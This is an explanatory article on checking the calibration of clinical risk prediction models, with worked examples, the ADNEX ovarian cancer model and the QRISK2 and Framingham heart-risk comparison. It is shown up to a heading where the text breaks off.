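# Calibration of machine-learning risk predictions in medicine

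## Predicted risks, and the ways to check them against what happened

A clinical prediction model, or risk model, takes information about a patient, such as age, diagnoses, laboratory results or a scan, and returns the probability that the patient has a disease or will have some event within a stated time. The event may be death, cancer or the need for a breathing machine. Some risk models are logistic regressions with a few predictors, such as one that estimates the risk of a permanent stoma (a surgical opening for the bowel) after an operation for colon cancer. Others are deep neural networks, such as one that takes an electrocardiogram with a normal rhythm and estimates the chance of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors use the probability to decide on a treatment or a further test, and patients use it to know what to expect.

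A patient either has the event or does not, so a predicted risk of 20% can be checked only against the outcomes of a group of patients. If 300 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 60 should have the event. Calibration is this agreement between predicted risks and observed event frequencies. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well a model gives higher risks to patients who have the event than to those who do not.

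A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) use the example of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. Even if such a model ranks couples well, a probability that is much too high gives them false hope, and one that is much too low can lead a couple with good prospects to have treatment with harmful side effects. Van Calster and colleagues add that, according to systematic reviews, researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

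### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 patients fall into three groups, and everyone in a group has the same true risk of an event. Model A predicts each patient's true risk exactly, while Model B predicts risks that are too high.

| Patients | True risk | Events | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 30 | 5% | 10% |
| 300 | 20% | 60 | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 60% | 60 | 60% | 90% |

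The event happens to 150 patients, so the prevalence, the share of patients who have the event, is 15%. The example assumes that each group has exactly the number of events its true risk implies. In real cohorts that number varies by chance, and researchers can't observe a patient's true risk, only whether the patient had the event.

### Discrimination and the AUC

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the model discriminates no better than chance, and 1 means it discriminates perfectly. Many medical papers report the c-statistic, which equals the AUC when the outcome is yes-or-no.

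The AUC calculation pairs every patient who had the event with every patient who did not, which gives 150 × 850 = 127,500 pairs. The 60 patients with the event in the middle group have higher predictions than the 570 event-free patients in the lowest group, which gives 34,200 correctly ordered pairs. The 60 patients with the event in the top group have higher predictions than the 810 event-free patients in the two lower groups, which adds 48,600. In another 33,900 pairs, both patients come from the same group and have the same prediction, so by convention each pair counts as half. The remaining pairs are in the wrong order and count as zero. The total is 99,750 out of 127,500, an AUC of 0.78.

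This count uses only the order of the predictions. Model B puts the three groups in the same order as model A, so its AUC is also 0.78. Any change to the predictions that keeps patients in the same order leaves the AUC unchanged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that this includes dividing every probability by 100. Model A would then give its sickest hundred patients a risk of 0.6% instead of 60%.

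A simulation shows that predicted risks can be much too high or too low without any change in the AUC. It drew 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each from a logistic model with four predictors, a prevalence of about 30% and an AUC of 0.746, and compared the correct probabilities with ten distorted versions. Eight of the distortions kept the patients in the same order of risk, so the AUC stayed at 0.746, but the number of events that happened ranged from 0.40 to 2.30 times the number predicted.

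The AUC is still a valid measure of discrimination, and Van Calster and colleagues defend it against the common complaint that it misleads when events are rare. But it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, which matters when someone acts on them. A doctor who treats every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more would treat 400 of the 1,000 patients using model A and all of them using model B.

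### Reading a calibration curve

A calibration curve plots observed event frequency on the vertical axis against predicted risk on the horizontal axis. Machine-learning researchers often call it a reliability diagram. If f(x) is the prediction for a patient with characteristics x, the curve shows P(y = 1 | f(x)), the probability of the event among patients who share that prediction. Calibration is perfect when this probability equals f(x) at every level of risk, which makes the curve a diagonal line.

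Model A's three points lie on the diagonal. Model B predicts risks of 10%, 40% and 90%, but the observed rates are 5%, 20% and 60%. Its points are all below the diagonal, which means the model overestimates risk. A curve above the diagonal means underestimation.

Many curves cross the diagonal in an S-shape because the predictions are too extreme or too moderate. When they are too extreme, high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. In an example from *Perioperative risk scores*, the predicted risk is near 100% in a group where 75% of patients have the event, and near 0% in a group where 25% do. Overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its development data, typically makes predictions too extreme. Predictions that are too moderate are too close to the prevalence, so their curve starts below the diagonal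 and ends above it.

Models often give nearly every patient a different predicted risk, so an analyst has to estimate the observed frequency of events at each level of risk. One method divides patients by predicted risk into five or ten groups of equal size and plots each group's event frequency against its average prediction. The plot depends on where the groups are divided, and patients with quite different predictions can end up in the same group. Another method fits a smooth curve to the individual outcomes, using a technique such as loess (local regression) or splines.

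Measures such as the integrated calibration index and the expected calibration error reduce the calibration plot to an average gap from the diagonal, losing the direction of the error and where it occurs. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues, after reviewing 32 performance measures, named the calibration curve, preferably smoothed, as the one calibration result that every validation study should report. Their other essentials are the AUC, a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event, and a measure of clinical utility. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same list.

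### The O:E ratio, the intercept and the slope

The simplest summary of calibration compares two totals. With yᵢ equal to 1 if patient i had the event and 0 if not, and pᵢ the predicted risk,

O:E ratio = Σ yᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Model A predicts 30 + 60 + 60 = 150 events and 150 occur, so its observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio is 1. Model B predicts 60 + 120 + 90 = 270, so its O:E ratio is 150/270 = 0.56. A ratio below 1 means the model overestimates risk on average, and a ratio above 1 means it underestimates risk.

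The calibration intercept expresses the same kind of error on the scale of log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and the logit is their natural logarithm:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The analyst fits a logistic regression to the observed outcomes, with the logit of the model's prediction as the only predictor and its coefficient fixed at 1:

logit( P(y = 1) ) = a + logit(p)

Statisticians call a term with a fixed coefficient an offset. The regression estimates only a, the calibration intercept. This is the shift in log-odds that makes the predictions add up to the observed number of events. Zero is ideal, a negative value means the model overestimates risk, and a positive value means it underestimates risk. For model B the intercept is about −1.11, and adding it to the log-odds divides every patient's predicted odds by roughly three. Predictions of 10%, 40% and 90% become 3.5%,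 18% and 75%, which gives a total of 150 expected events.

The total is now right, but the predictions for individual groups are not. Patients with a true risk of 5% have a prediction of 3.5%, and those with a true risk of 60% have a prediction of 75%. Model B's original predictions were too extreme as well as too high. Its whole curve lay below the diagonal because the predictions were high enough to exceed the true risk even in low-risk groups.

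The calibration slope measures the spread. It comes from the same regression with the coefficient left free:

logit( P(y = 1) ) = c + b × logit(p)

The slope b is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. (A supplementary table in the 2024 preprint reverses these two meanings, but the main text is correct.) For model B the slope is about 0.76. The constant c, about −1.18 here, differs from the calibration intercept because the regression estimates it together with the slope. Correcting with both b and c changes model B's predictions to 5.5%, 18% and 62%, close to the true risks. The statistician David Cox set out this kind of regression in 1958.

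The simulation by Van Calster and colleagues also shows that the intercept and slope recover known errors. When they added 0.75 to every logit, the intercept was −0.75 and the slope stayed at 1.01. When they doubled every logit, the slope was 0.50, and when they divided every logit by 1.3, it was 1.31.

Such errors are common in external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from another place, time or setting. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries in people with chest pain. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centers, 31% of whom had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predictions were both too high and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, which alone would tend to make the predictions too low. The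 AUC was 0.69. Calibration improved after the researchers re-estimated the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck data.

A slope below 1 can appear even without a change of setting. The documentation of CalibrationCurves, an R package, gives an example in which a logistic regression trained on 1,000 simulated patients makes predictions for new patients from the same population. The AUC is 0.81, but the slope is 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.98).

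### Four levels of calibration

A risk model may be well calibrated by one definition but not by a stricter one. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues set out four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*.

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the prevalence. Another name for it is calibration-in-the-large.
- Weak calibration: the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.
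- Moderate calibration: among patients with the same predicted risk, the event frequency equals that risk, at every level of risk.
- Strong calibration: the event frequency equals the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values.

Model B lacks mean calibration, the lowest level, because its average prediction is 27% and the prevalence is 15%. Adjusting the intercept gives it mean calibration, but its predictions for individual groups are still wrong. Correcting the spread of the predictions then gives it weak calibration. It still lacks moderate calibration, because 60% of patients with a prediction of 62% have the event, as do 20% of those with a prediction of 18%, but these differences are too small to matter here.

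A model with the wrong form can be miscalibrated even when its calibration intercept and slope are perfect. Van Calster and colleagues simulated data in which risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a logistic regression that used the raw value. The intercept and slope were perfect on the development data, as they always are when an ordinary logistic regression is checked on the data used to fit it, but the smooth calibration curve still deviated from the diagonal.

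Most people mean moderate calibration when they say "calibration", and model A has it. A rule that gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 15% is also moderately calibrated, since 15% of them have the event. But that rule has an AUC of 0.5 and doesn't help in choosing whom to treat, so calibration cannot replace discrimination.

A model can be moderately but not strongly calibrated when patients who share a prediction have different true risks. Suppose 300 patients have a predicted risk of 20%. Half have diabetes and a true risk of 30%, and the other half have no diabetes and a true risk of 10%. The group's average risk would still be 20%, so its point would stay on the diagonal, even though every patient's prediction would be wrong. If diabetes is one of the model's predictors, the model is not strongly calibrated. If the model does not use diabetes, it can still be strongly calibrated, because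 the definition covers only the predictors in the model.

Strong calibration is the level that matters for a patient who wants to know a personal risk. Van Calster and colleagues give four reasons why no real model can be expected to have it. The model would need the correct mathematical form, which is unknown and may not exist. Its coefficients come from a limited number of patients, which tends to make predictions too extreme. It would have to represent every curved relationship and every interaction between predictors correctly. Finally, doctors and laboratories measure predictors with error, and the error can differ between hospitals.

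Strong calibration is also nearly impossible to check. In one simulation, four predictors with three possible values each made 81 combinations. In a validation set of 100 patients, many combinations had only one patient, so their observed frequency was either 0 or 100%. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation, the observed frequencies still did not match the predicted risks, although the model had the correct form. They matched almost perfectly only with 10 million patients in each set.

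For these reasons they recommend aiming for moderate calibration and warn that pursuing strong calibration leads to complicated models that overfit. They also prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are on average no worse than treating everyone or treating no one, measured by net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives. The proof covers averages over a population, so the model can still lead to poor decisions for subgroups like the patients with diabetes above.

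Models can fail to reach even weak calibration when they are developed on thousands of patients. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and compared conventional methods with tabular foundation models, neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. A model counted as weakly calibrated if its average predicted risk was close to the truth, its intercept was within 0.1 of 0 and its slope was within 0.1 of 1. With 3,000 development patients, a penalized logistic regression and two of the three foundation models met this standard in 63% to 83% of simulated samples at a prevalence of 10% or 30%, and in 35% to 50% at a prevalence of 3%. The third foundation model did much worse.

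The standard is strict, since a slope of 0.88 counts as a failure. With an intercept of 0, that slope means a predicted risk of 90% should have been 87%. Even so, Ebrahim's results make it unsafe to assume that 3,000 patients are enough, particularly when the event is rare.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed the score that carries his name in 1950, as a way to check weather forecasts that came as probabilities. It is the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome:

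Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In model B's lowest group, each of the 30 patients with the event contributes (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and each of the 570 others contributes 0.01, so the group contributes 30 in total. The middle group contributes 60 and the top group 33. Dividing the sum, 123, by 1,000 patients gives a Brier score of 0.123. The same calculation gives 0.1005 for model A.

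These numbers mean little without a reference point. The usual reference is the null model, which gives everyone the prevalence. If the prevalence is π, a share π of patients contribute (1 − π)² each and a share 1 − π contribute π² each, which simplifies to π(1 − π). In the example this is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The scaled Brier score uses it as a baseline:

Scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score / null Brier score)

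Model A has a scaled Brier score of 0.21 and model B has 0.04. By this measure, model B is hardly better than predicting a 15% risk for everyone, although the two models have the same AUC. The score can also be negative, as in the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, where one distorted model kept the AUC of 0.746 but had a scaled Brier score of −1.10.

The null Brier score shrinks as events become rarer. It is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. The preprint of the 2024 guidance mistakenly gives 0.09 for a prevalence of 1%. At that prevalence, a Brier score of 0.02 is about twice as bad as the null model's, even though it looks excellent.

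In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. For predictions that take K distinct values, let nₖ be the number of patients with prediction Pₖ, oₖ the event frequency among them, and π the overall prevalence. Then:

Reliability = Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − Pₖ)²

Resolution = Σ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − π)²

Uncertainty = π(1 − π)

Reliability is the average squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' event frequencies lie from the prevalence, so a high value is good. Uncertainty is the null Brier score, which no model can change. For model B, reliability is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.20² + 0.1 × 0.30² = 0.0225, and resolution is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.027.

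| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.027 | 0.1275 | 0.1005 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 0.0225 | 0.027 | 0.1275 | 0.123 | 0.04 |
| 15% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.1275 | 0.1275 | 0 |

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a shorter derivation that also explains what the parts mean. Reliability is the amount by which the Brier score falls when each prediction is replaced with the event frequency among the patients who received that prediction. This replacement turns model B into model A, so model B's reliability is 0.123 − 0.1005 = 0.0225. Resolution is the null model's score minus the score of the corrected predictions, 0.1275 − 0.1005 = 0.027. When nearly every patient has a unique prediction, analysts have to sort patients into groups first, and the three parts then no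 longer add up exactly to the original score.

Because the Brier score mixes these things, people often read too much into it. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists five mistakes, among them the belief that a perfect model scores 0. For a patient whose true risk is q and whose predicted risk is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

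The expected Brier score is lowest when the predicted risk p equals the true risk q. That minimum is q(1 − q), which is above 0 unless the event is certain or impossible, so Model A scores 0.1005 even though all its risks are correct. A score of exactly 0 would require every prediction to be either 0% or 100% and correct, and Hoessly thinks it would more likely indicate an error in the analysis than a perfect model.

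The formula also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which can produce rankings that doctors would dispute. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, a prediction of 0% has an expected score of 0.100 and a prediction of 25% has one of 0.1125. The Brier score therefore favors the model that rules the event out.

A low Brier score does not prove good calibration. Hoessly simulated two health outcomes with risks from American survey data: osteoporosis, which 7% of people had, and smoking, at 26%. Predictions for osteoporosis that were 10 percentage points too high for everyone had a median Brier score of 0.064, while predictions for smoking that equaled the true risks scored 0.168. The badly calibrated predictions had the lower score because osteoporosis is rarer and its risks lie closer to zero. The same problem can arise between cohorts with equal prevalence,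 because the spread of true risks can differ. Brier scores are safe to compare only between models tested on the same patients.

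## An ovarian cancer model that ranks well but underestimates risk

ADNEX (Assessment of Different NEoplasias in the adneXa) is a model that estimates the probability that a mass in a woman's ovaries, fallopian tubes or the tissue around them is malignant. Women with a benign mass often need only follow-up or a small operation, while those with a malignant one do better at a specialized cancer center. Doctors therefore want a good estimate of the risk before surgery.

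The International Ovarian Tumor Analysis (IOTA) group developed ADNEX with data from 5,909 women who joined its studies between 1999 and 2012 and had surgery at 24 centers in ten countries. The model is a form of logistic regression with nine predictors: age, the type of center, the blood level of the protein CA125, and six ultrasound findings, such as the size of the mass and how much of it is solid. It estimates a separate risk for each of four kinds of malignant tumor, and these risks add up to the overall risk of malignancy. A second version omits CA125. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024) report in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer* that national guidelines in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden include ADNEX, and that manufacturers have begun to build it into ultrasound machines.

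Van Calster and colleagues used ADNEX as the worked example in their guidance on performance measures. Their data came from an external validation in 894 women who joined the study between 2015 and 2019 and had surgery. Of these women, 434 (49%) had a malignant tumor.

### Reading the four numbers

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.17 to 1.29 |
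| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.62 to 1.01 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.05 |

An AUC of 0.91 is very good discrimination, but the predicted risks were too low.

The O:E ratio of 1.23 is the number of malignant tumors, 434, divided by the sum of the predicted risks, about 353. The average predicted risk was about 40%, but 49% of the women had a malignant tumor. The whole interval lies above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

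The intercept measures the same shortfall in log-odds. The odds of malignancy were on average about 2.25 times as high as ADNEX predicted (e^0.81 ≈ 2.25), with an interval of 1.9 to 2.7. The slope is close to 1 and its interval includes 1, so there is no clear sign that the predictions were too extreme or too moderate. Together, the intercept and slope indicate that the predictions were too low by a roughly constant amount in log-odds, which is the easiest kind of miscalibration to correct.

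### Drawing the curve in two ways

Van Calster and colleagues plotted the calibration curve with ten groups of equal size and again with loess. Both versions lay almost entirely above the diagonal. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 9.1 percentage points for the ten groups (the expected calibration error) and 9.4 for the loess curve (the integrated calibration index, or ICI). The average prediction was 9 points below the prevalence, so almost all of the gap was underestimation.

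Dividing the 894 women into ten equal groups by predicted risk leaves about 89 in each. If nine women in a group have a malignant tumor, the observed frequency is 10%, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 18%. The group boundaries also depend on the number of patients rather than on any medical decision. In this cohort, 316 women had a predicted risk below 10%, the usual threshold for more extensive surgery. The three lowest groups contain about 268 women, so the fourth group's point on the plot averages about 48 women below the threshold with about 41 above it, whom doctors would treat differently.

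Loess avoids these cuts. At each level of risk, it fits a small regression to the women with the nearest predictions, giving the closest ones the most weight. The analyst, or a rule in the software, has to choose how many neighbors to include. Including too many hides real bends in the curve, while including too few makes it follow chance clusters of outcomes. Because the line is continuous, it looks as reliable where it is based on five patients as where it is based on hundreds.

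In *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling*, Barreñada, De Cock Campo and colleagues (2025) tested smoothing methods on simulated patients modeled on women from ten hospitals, so they knew each hospital's true curve. When the true risks came from a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method, loess came closest to the true curve only with more than about 500 malignant tumors per hospital. With fewer, a method that also used information from the other hospitals did better. The ADNEX validation had 434 malignant tumors in total, so the small bends in its smooth curve are much less reliable than its consistent position above the diagonal.

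Neither version shows how many patients have each level of risk, so a plot of the predicted risks belongs beside the curve, with separate distributions for patients with and without the event. For ADNEX, most women with benign tumors had very low predictions, while those with malignant tumors mostly had moderate to high predictions, which were more spread out. The published results imply average predictions of about 15% for benign tumors and 66% for malignant ones. The plot would also reveal a well-calibrated but useless model that gave every woman a risk of 49%, because its two distributions would be identical.

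### What a predicted risk of 10% meant

Adding the intercept to the logit of a patient's predicted risk gives a rough corrected risk. A predicted risk of 10% has a logit of −2.20. Adding 0.81 gives −1.39, which corresponds to a risk of 20%. Using the ends of the intercept's confidence interval instead gives 17% or 23%. The same calculation changes a prediction of 5% to 11% and one of 40% to 60%.

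These figures matter because doctors commonly perform more extensive surgery when a woman's estimated risk is at least 10%, and a conservative operation otherwise. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that treats a malignant tumor. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds between 5% and 40%, depending on how they weighed unnecessary extensive surgery against operating too conservatively on a malignant tumor.

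If the intercept held at every level of risk, a doctor who followed the 10% rule with ADNEX would be using a true-risk threshold of about 20%, which means accepting only four unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. A woman with a true risk of 15% would have a predicted risk of about 7% and get the conservative operation, even though her doctor meant to choose the extensive one for anyone above 10%.

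In the validation, 414 of the 578 women with a predicted risk of at least 10% had a malignant tumor, as did 20 of the 316 women below that threshold. Miscalibration did not cause all 20 of these errors. If 100 women each have a true risk of 5%, about five will have a malignant tumor, and a perfectly calibrated model would still put all 100 below the threshold.

### Recalibration, and why accuracy got worse

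Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated ADNEX, correcting its predictions with the same regression that gives the calibration slope.

| Measure | Before | After | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 | Strictly proper |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.47 | 0.53 | Strictly proper |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 | Semi-proper |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 | Semi-proper |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 | Semi-proper |
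| Accuracy at 10% | 0.79 | 0.69 | Improper |
| F1 score at 10% | 0.82 | 0.76 | Improper |
| Diagnostic odds ratio at 10% | 37 | 43 | Improper |

Recalibration raised every prediction but kept the women in the same order, so the AUC did not change. The O:E ratio had to be exactly 1 because the regression used the outcomes of the same 894 women. The table therefore shows how the measures respond to better probabilities, but not how well the recalibrated model would work in new patients.

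Recalibration reduced accuracy, the share of women on the correct side of the 10% risk threshold. Based on the published sensitivity and specificity, it raised the number of women at or above the threshold from 578 to 696. Of the additional 118, 13 had a malignant tumor and 105 had a benign one, which left seven malignant tumors below the threshold. Accuracy gives all errors the same weight, so it counts this as 13 gains and 105 losses.

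A doctor who chose a 10% threshold would accept up to nine unnecessary operations to find one more malignant tumor. The 13 additional tumors would therefore justify up to 117 unnecessary operations, slightly more than the 105 extra ones. Net benefit, which uses this weighting, rose only slightly, so in this cohort the underestimation did little harm at the 10% threshold, even though it made many of the predictions badly wrong.

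The 118 women had recalibrated risks between 10% and about 20%, and 13 of them (11%) had a malignant tumor. The model may have underestimated their risk by less than the translation from 10% to 20% suggests, because that translation uses the intercept, which is an average over all risks. With only 13 malignant tumors, though, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

A performance measure is proper if correct probabilities give the best expected value. It is strictly proper if only the correct probabilities do so, as with the Brier score. It is semi-proper if other predictions can tie with the correct probabilities for the best value, as with the AUC. With an improper measure, wrong probabilities can score better than the correct ones.

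Accuracy at a 10% threshold is improper, meaning that a wrong prediction can have a better expected score than the correct one. Suppose a patient's true risk is 20%. The correct prediction puts her above the threshold, and that classification is right 20% of the time. A prediction of 5% puts her below it, and that classification is right 80% of the time. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is better for the correct prediction (0.160) than for the wrong one (0.1825). At a 50% threshold, accuracy is semi-proper, meaning that no wrong prediction has a better expected score than the correct one, but few medical decisions have a threshold that high.

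The same effect was larger in the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues. At a 10% threshold, the correct probabilities had an accuracy of 41%. A distorted version, which pushed every risk below 50% toward 0% and every other risk toward 100%, had a higher accuracy of 74% but a lower net benefit, 0.096 compared with 0.231 for the correct probabilities.

An improper measure sometimes moves in the right direction. The diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of the event above and below the threshold, improved after recalibration. But readers can't tell from a change in an improper measure whether the probabilities became better or worse.

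The 2024 preprint also classes the ICI as strictly proper, which is doubtful. Predicting the prevalence for every patient also gives an expected gap of zero from the diagonal, so the correct probabilities are not the only ones that achieve the best ICI.

### What the guidance recommends, and its reasons

Van Calster and colleagues wrote the guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative that advises researchers on statistical methods. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, as a Viewpoint in December 2025. It assesses 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, and it should either describe only statistical performance or fully account for the consequences of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures meet both requirements, 14 meet one, and the F1 score meets neither.

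The four recommended items describe different aspects of a model's performance. A poor AUC suggests that the model needs better predictors, but even a high AUC doesn't prove that the model is useful, because the AUC ignores what happens to patients after a right or wrong decision. The calibration curve shows where in the range the predicted probabilities are wrong. The plot of predicted risks shows how they are distributed in each outcome group. Only net benefit, plotted across a range of reasonable thresholds, bears directly on whether using the model would improve decisions. At every threshold from 5% to 40%, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than performing extensive surgery on everyone or on no one.

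The guidance also advises against several popular measures, including the area under the precision-recall curve and the F1 score. Both ignore patients without the event whom the model correctly places below the threshold. These patients are spared unnecessary treatment, so leaving them out distorts the result. Van Calster and colleagues disagree with researchers who prefer these measures for rare events. They argue that an event's rarity is separate from the harm of missing it, and that net benefit already accounts for that harm.

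They also object to choosing the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. That method treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, which almost no doctor believes. They consider the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, long the standard check of calibration, outdated. It can miss serious problems in a small study and flag a trivial error in a very large one, and its p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the miscalibration.

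The recommendations are less strict when researchers test a model on the population it was developed in. In that case the O:E ratio is normally close to 1, and the slope may be enough to detect overfitting. For external validation, the guidance strongly recommends a calibration curve with confidence intervals. It covers only yes-or-no outcomes.

### Before and after menopause

Van Calster and colleagues also plotted separate calibration curves for women before and after menopause, without giving an intercept or O:E ratio for either group. ADNEX uses age as a predictor but not menopausal status, so it could underestimate risk more in one group than in the other, and a single curve for all women would not show this.

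Other studies compare only discrimination in the two groups. In the 2024 review by Barreñada and colleagues, the pooled AUC for ADNEX with CA125 was 0.91 before menopause and 0.92 after. At the 10% threshold, sensitivity was higher and specificity lower in postmenopausal women. These results suggest that ADNEX ranks both groups about equally well, but they don't show whether a predicted 10% corresponds to the same actual risk in each.

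### Calibration in other ADNEX studies

The same review found 47 external validations with 17,007 tumors and a pooled AUC of 0.93. Only four presented a calibration plot, and only one reported an intercept and a slope, so the reviewers could not pool calibration results. The predicted risks were close to the observed frequencies in three of the four. They were slightly too low in the largest, *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer*, a 2020 study of 4,905 patients who had surgery or follow-up. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models*, covered 11 studies that tested ADNEX against an older score. It also had to leave out calibration because the studies hadn't reported it.

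Newer studies mostly agree with the results from the 894 women. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ADNEX in 429 women who had surgery at a hospital in Nanjing, China, of whom 27% had a malignant tumor. The AUC was 0.92, the intercept 0.865 and the slope 1.02, almost the same pattern as in the European data. With this intercept, a predicted risk of 10% would correspond to an actual risk of about 21%. This result needs caution because the hospital's dataset left out women with three common benign diagnoses, including endometriotic cysts. Leaving them out raises the share of malignant tumors, which would make ADNEX appear to underestimate risk even if it were well calibrated for all patients.

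Selection for surgery can't fully explain the underestimation, which also appeared in routine care. In *Evaluation of the IOTA ADNEX Model, Two‐Step Strategy and RMI*, Karlsen, Dreisler and colleagues (2026) followed 966 Danish patients, about a quarter of whom had a benign mass and no operation. ADNEX slightly underestimated risks between about 5% and 20%, the range that contains the usual thresholds. One cause may be that the researchers treated solid tissue, papillary projections (small growths inside a cyst) or fluid in the abdomen as absent if a clinician had not noted it, which lowers the predicted risk.

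In the Danish data, malignant or borderline tumors made up 44% of the cases at the specialized hospital and 8% elsewhere. For the other hospitals and clinics, where doctors decide whom to refer, Karlsen and colleagues favored a threshold of 15%. At that threshold, doctors would refer about 14% of patients and detect about 63% of the malignant tumors. If ADNEX underestimates risk in this range, patients with a predicted risk just below 15% have a true risk above 15%.

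An average curve can hide such differences between hospitals. In their 2025 paper, Barreñada and colleagues applied ADNEX without CA125 to 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, which they combined into 14 centers. All their methods gave an average curve above the diagonal, but the prevalence of malignancy ranged from 16% to 72% between centers, while the average predicted risk ranged only from 10% to 53%. They therefore recommend plotting a prediction interval around the curve, which shows where the observed frequency at a new hospital would probably fall. In their simulations these intervals were often too narrow, particularly at risks far from the prevalence, so even a plot that includes one may understate how much calibration differs between hospitals.

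## Two heart-risk models with similar AUCs and different treatment decisions

ADNEX underestimated risk, but this did little harm at the threshold doctors use. In a comparison of two British heart-risk models, however, miscalibration nearly doubled the number of men selected for treatment.

Both models estimate a person's risk of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack, angina or a stroke, within ten years. The NICE Framingham equation is an American equation from 1991 with adjustments by NICE, which issues treatment guidance for the health service in England. QRISK2 was developed from the records of British general practices. Its predictors include ethnicity, family history and neighborhood deprivation, which the Framingham equation lacks. Under the guidance of the time, people with a ten-year risk of 20% or more were candidates for preventive treatment, such as a statin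 to lower cholesterol.

### The validation in two million patients

Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, tested the 2011 version of QRISK2 and the NICE Framingham equation on 2,084,445 patients from 364 general practices. None had cardiovascular disease or a statin prescription at the start. Between 1994 and 2008, 93,564 had a cardiovascular event.

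Half the patients had less than 5.75 years of follow-up, and only 14% had ten years or more. Collins and Altman therefore estimated the observed ten-year risk with the Kaplan-Meier method, which counts each patient for as long as the record lasts. A weakness of the study is that about 78% of patients had no recorded cholesterol ratio, a predictor in both models. The researchers filled the gaps with multiple imputation, which draws several plausible values for each missing one.

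The Framingham equation covers ages 35 to 74, so the comparison uses that range. Selection and event counts are per 1,000 people.

| | Men, QRISK2 | Men, Framingham | Women, QRISK2 | Women, Framingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.802 | 0.776 |
| Selected at 20% | 110 | 206 | 48 | 63 |
| Selected people with an event during follow-up | 18 | 27 | 8 | 9 |

QRISK2 and Framingham are a standard example of models with similar discrimination and different calibration, but the usual comparison of their AUCs is wrong. In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues gave an AUC of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but the first figure is for men and the second is for women. Within each sex, QRISK2 had the higher AUC, by 0.02 to 0.03. A BMJ editorial on the study, *The risks in risk prediction*, also describes QRISK2 as better in both discrimination and calibration.

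Framingham selected almost twice as many men as QRISK2 mainly because its predictions for men were about 5 percentage points too high at every age, not because of the small difference in AUC. With a threshold of 15%, QRISK2 selected 191 men per 1,000, 27 of whom had an event, close to Framingham's result at 20%. A doctor who used Framingham's 20% threshold was therefore treating men whose true risk was roughly 15% or higher.

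QRISK2's predictions agreed well with the observed risks except in the 10% of patients with the highest predicted risk. Its calibration slope was between 0.92 and 0.95 across three versions. In women, the observed risk rose nonlinearly with age, while Framingham's predictions rose linearly, so the size of Framingham's error depended on age.

### Why the decision needs a probability

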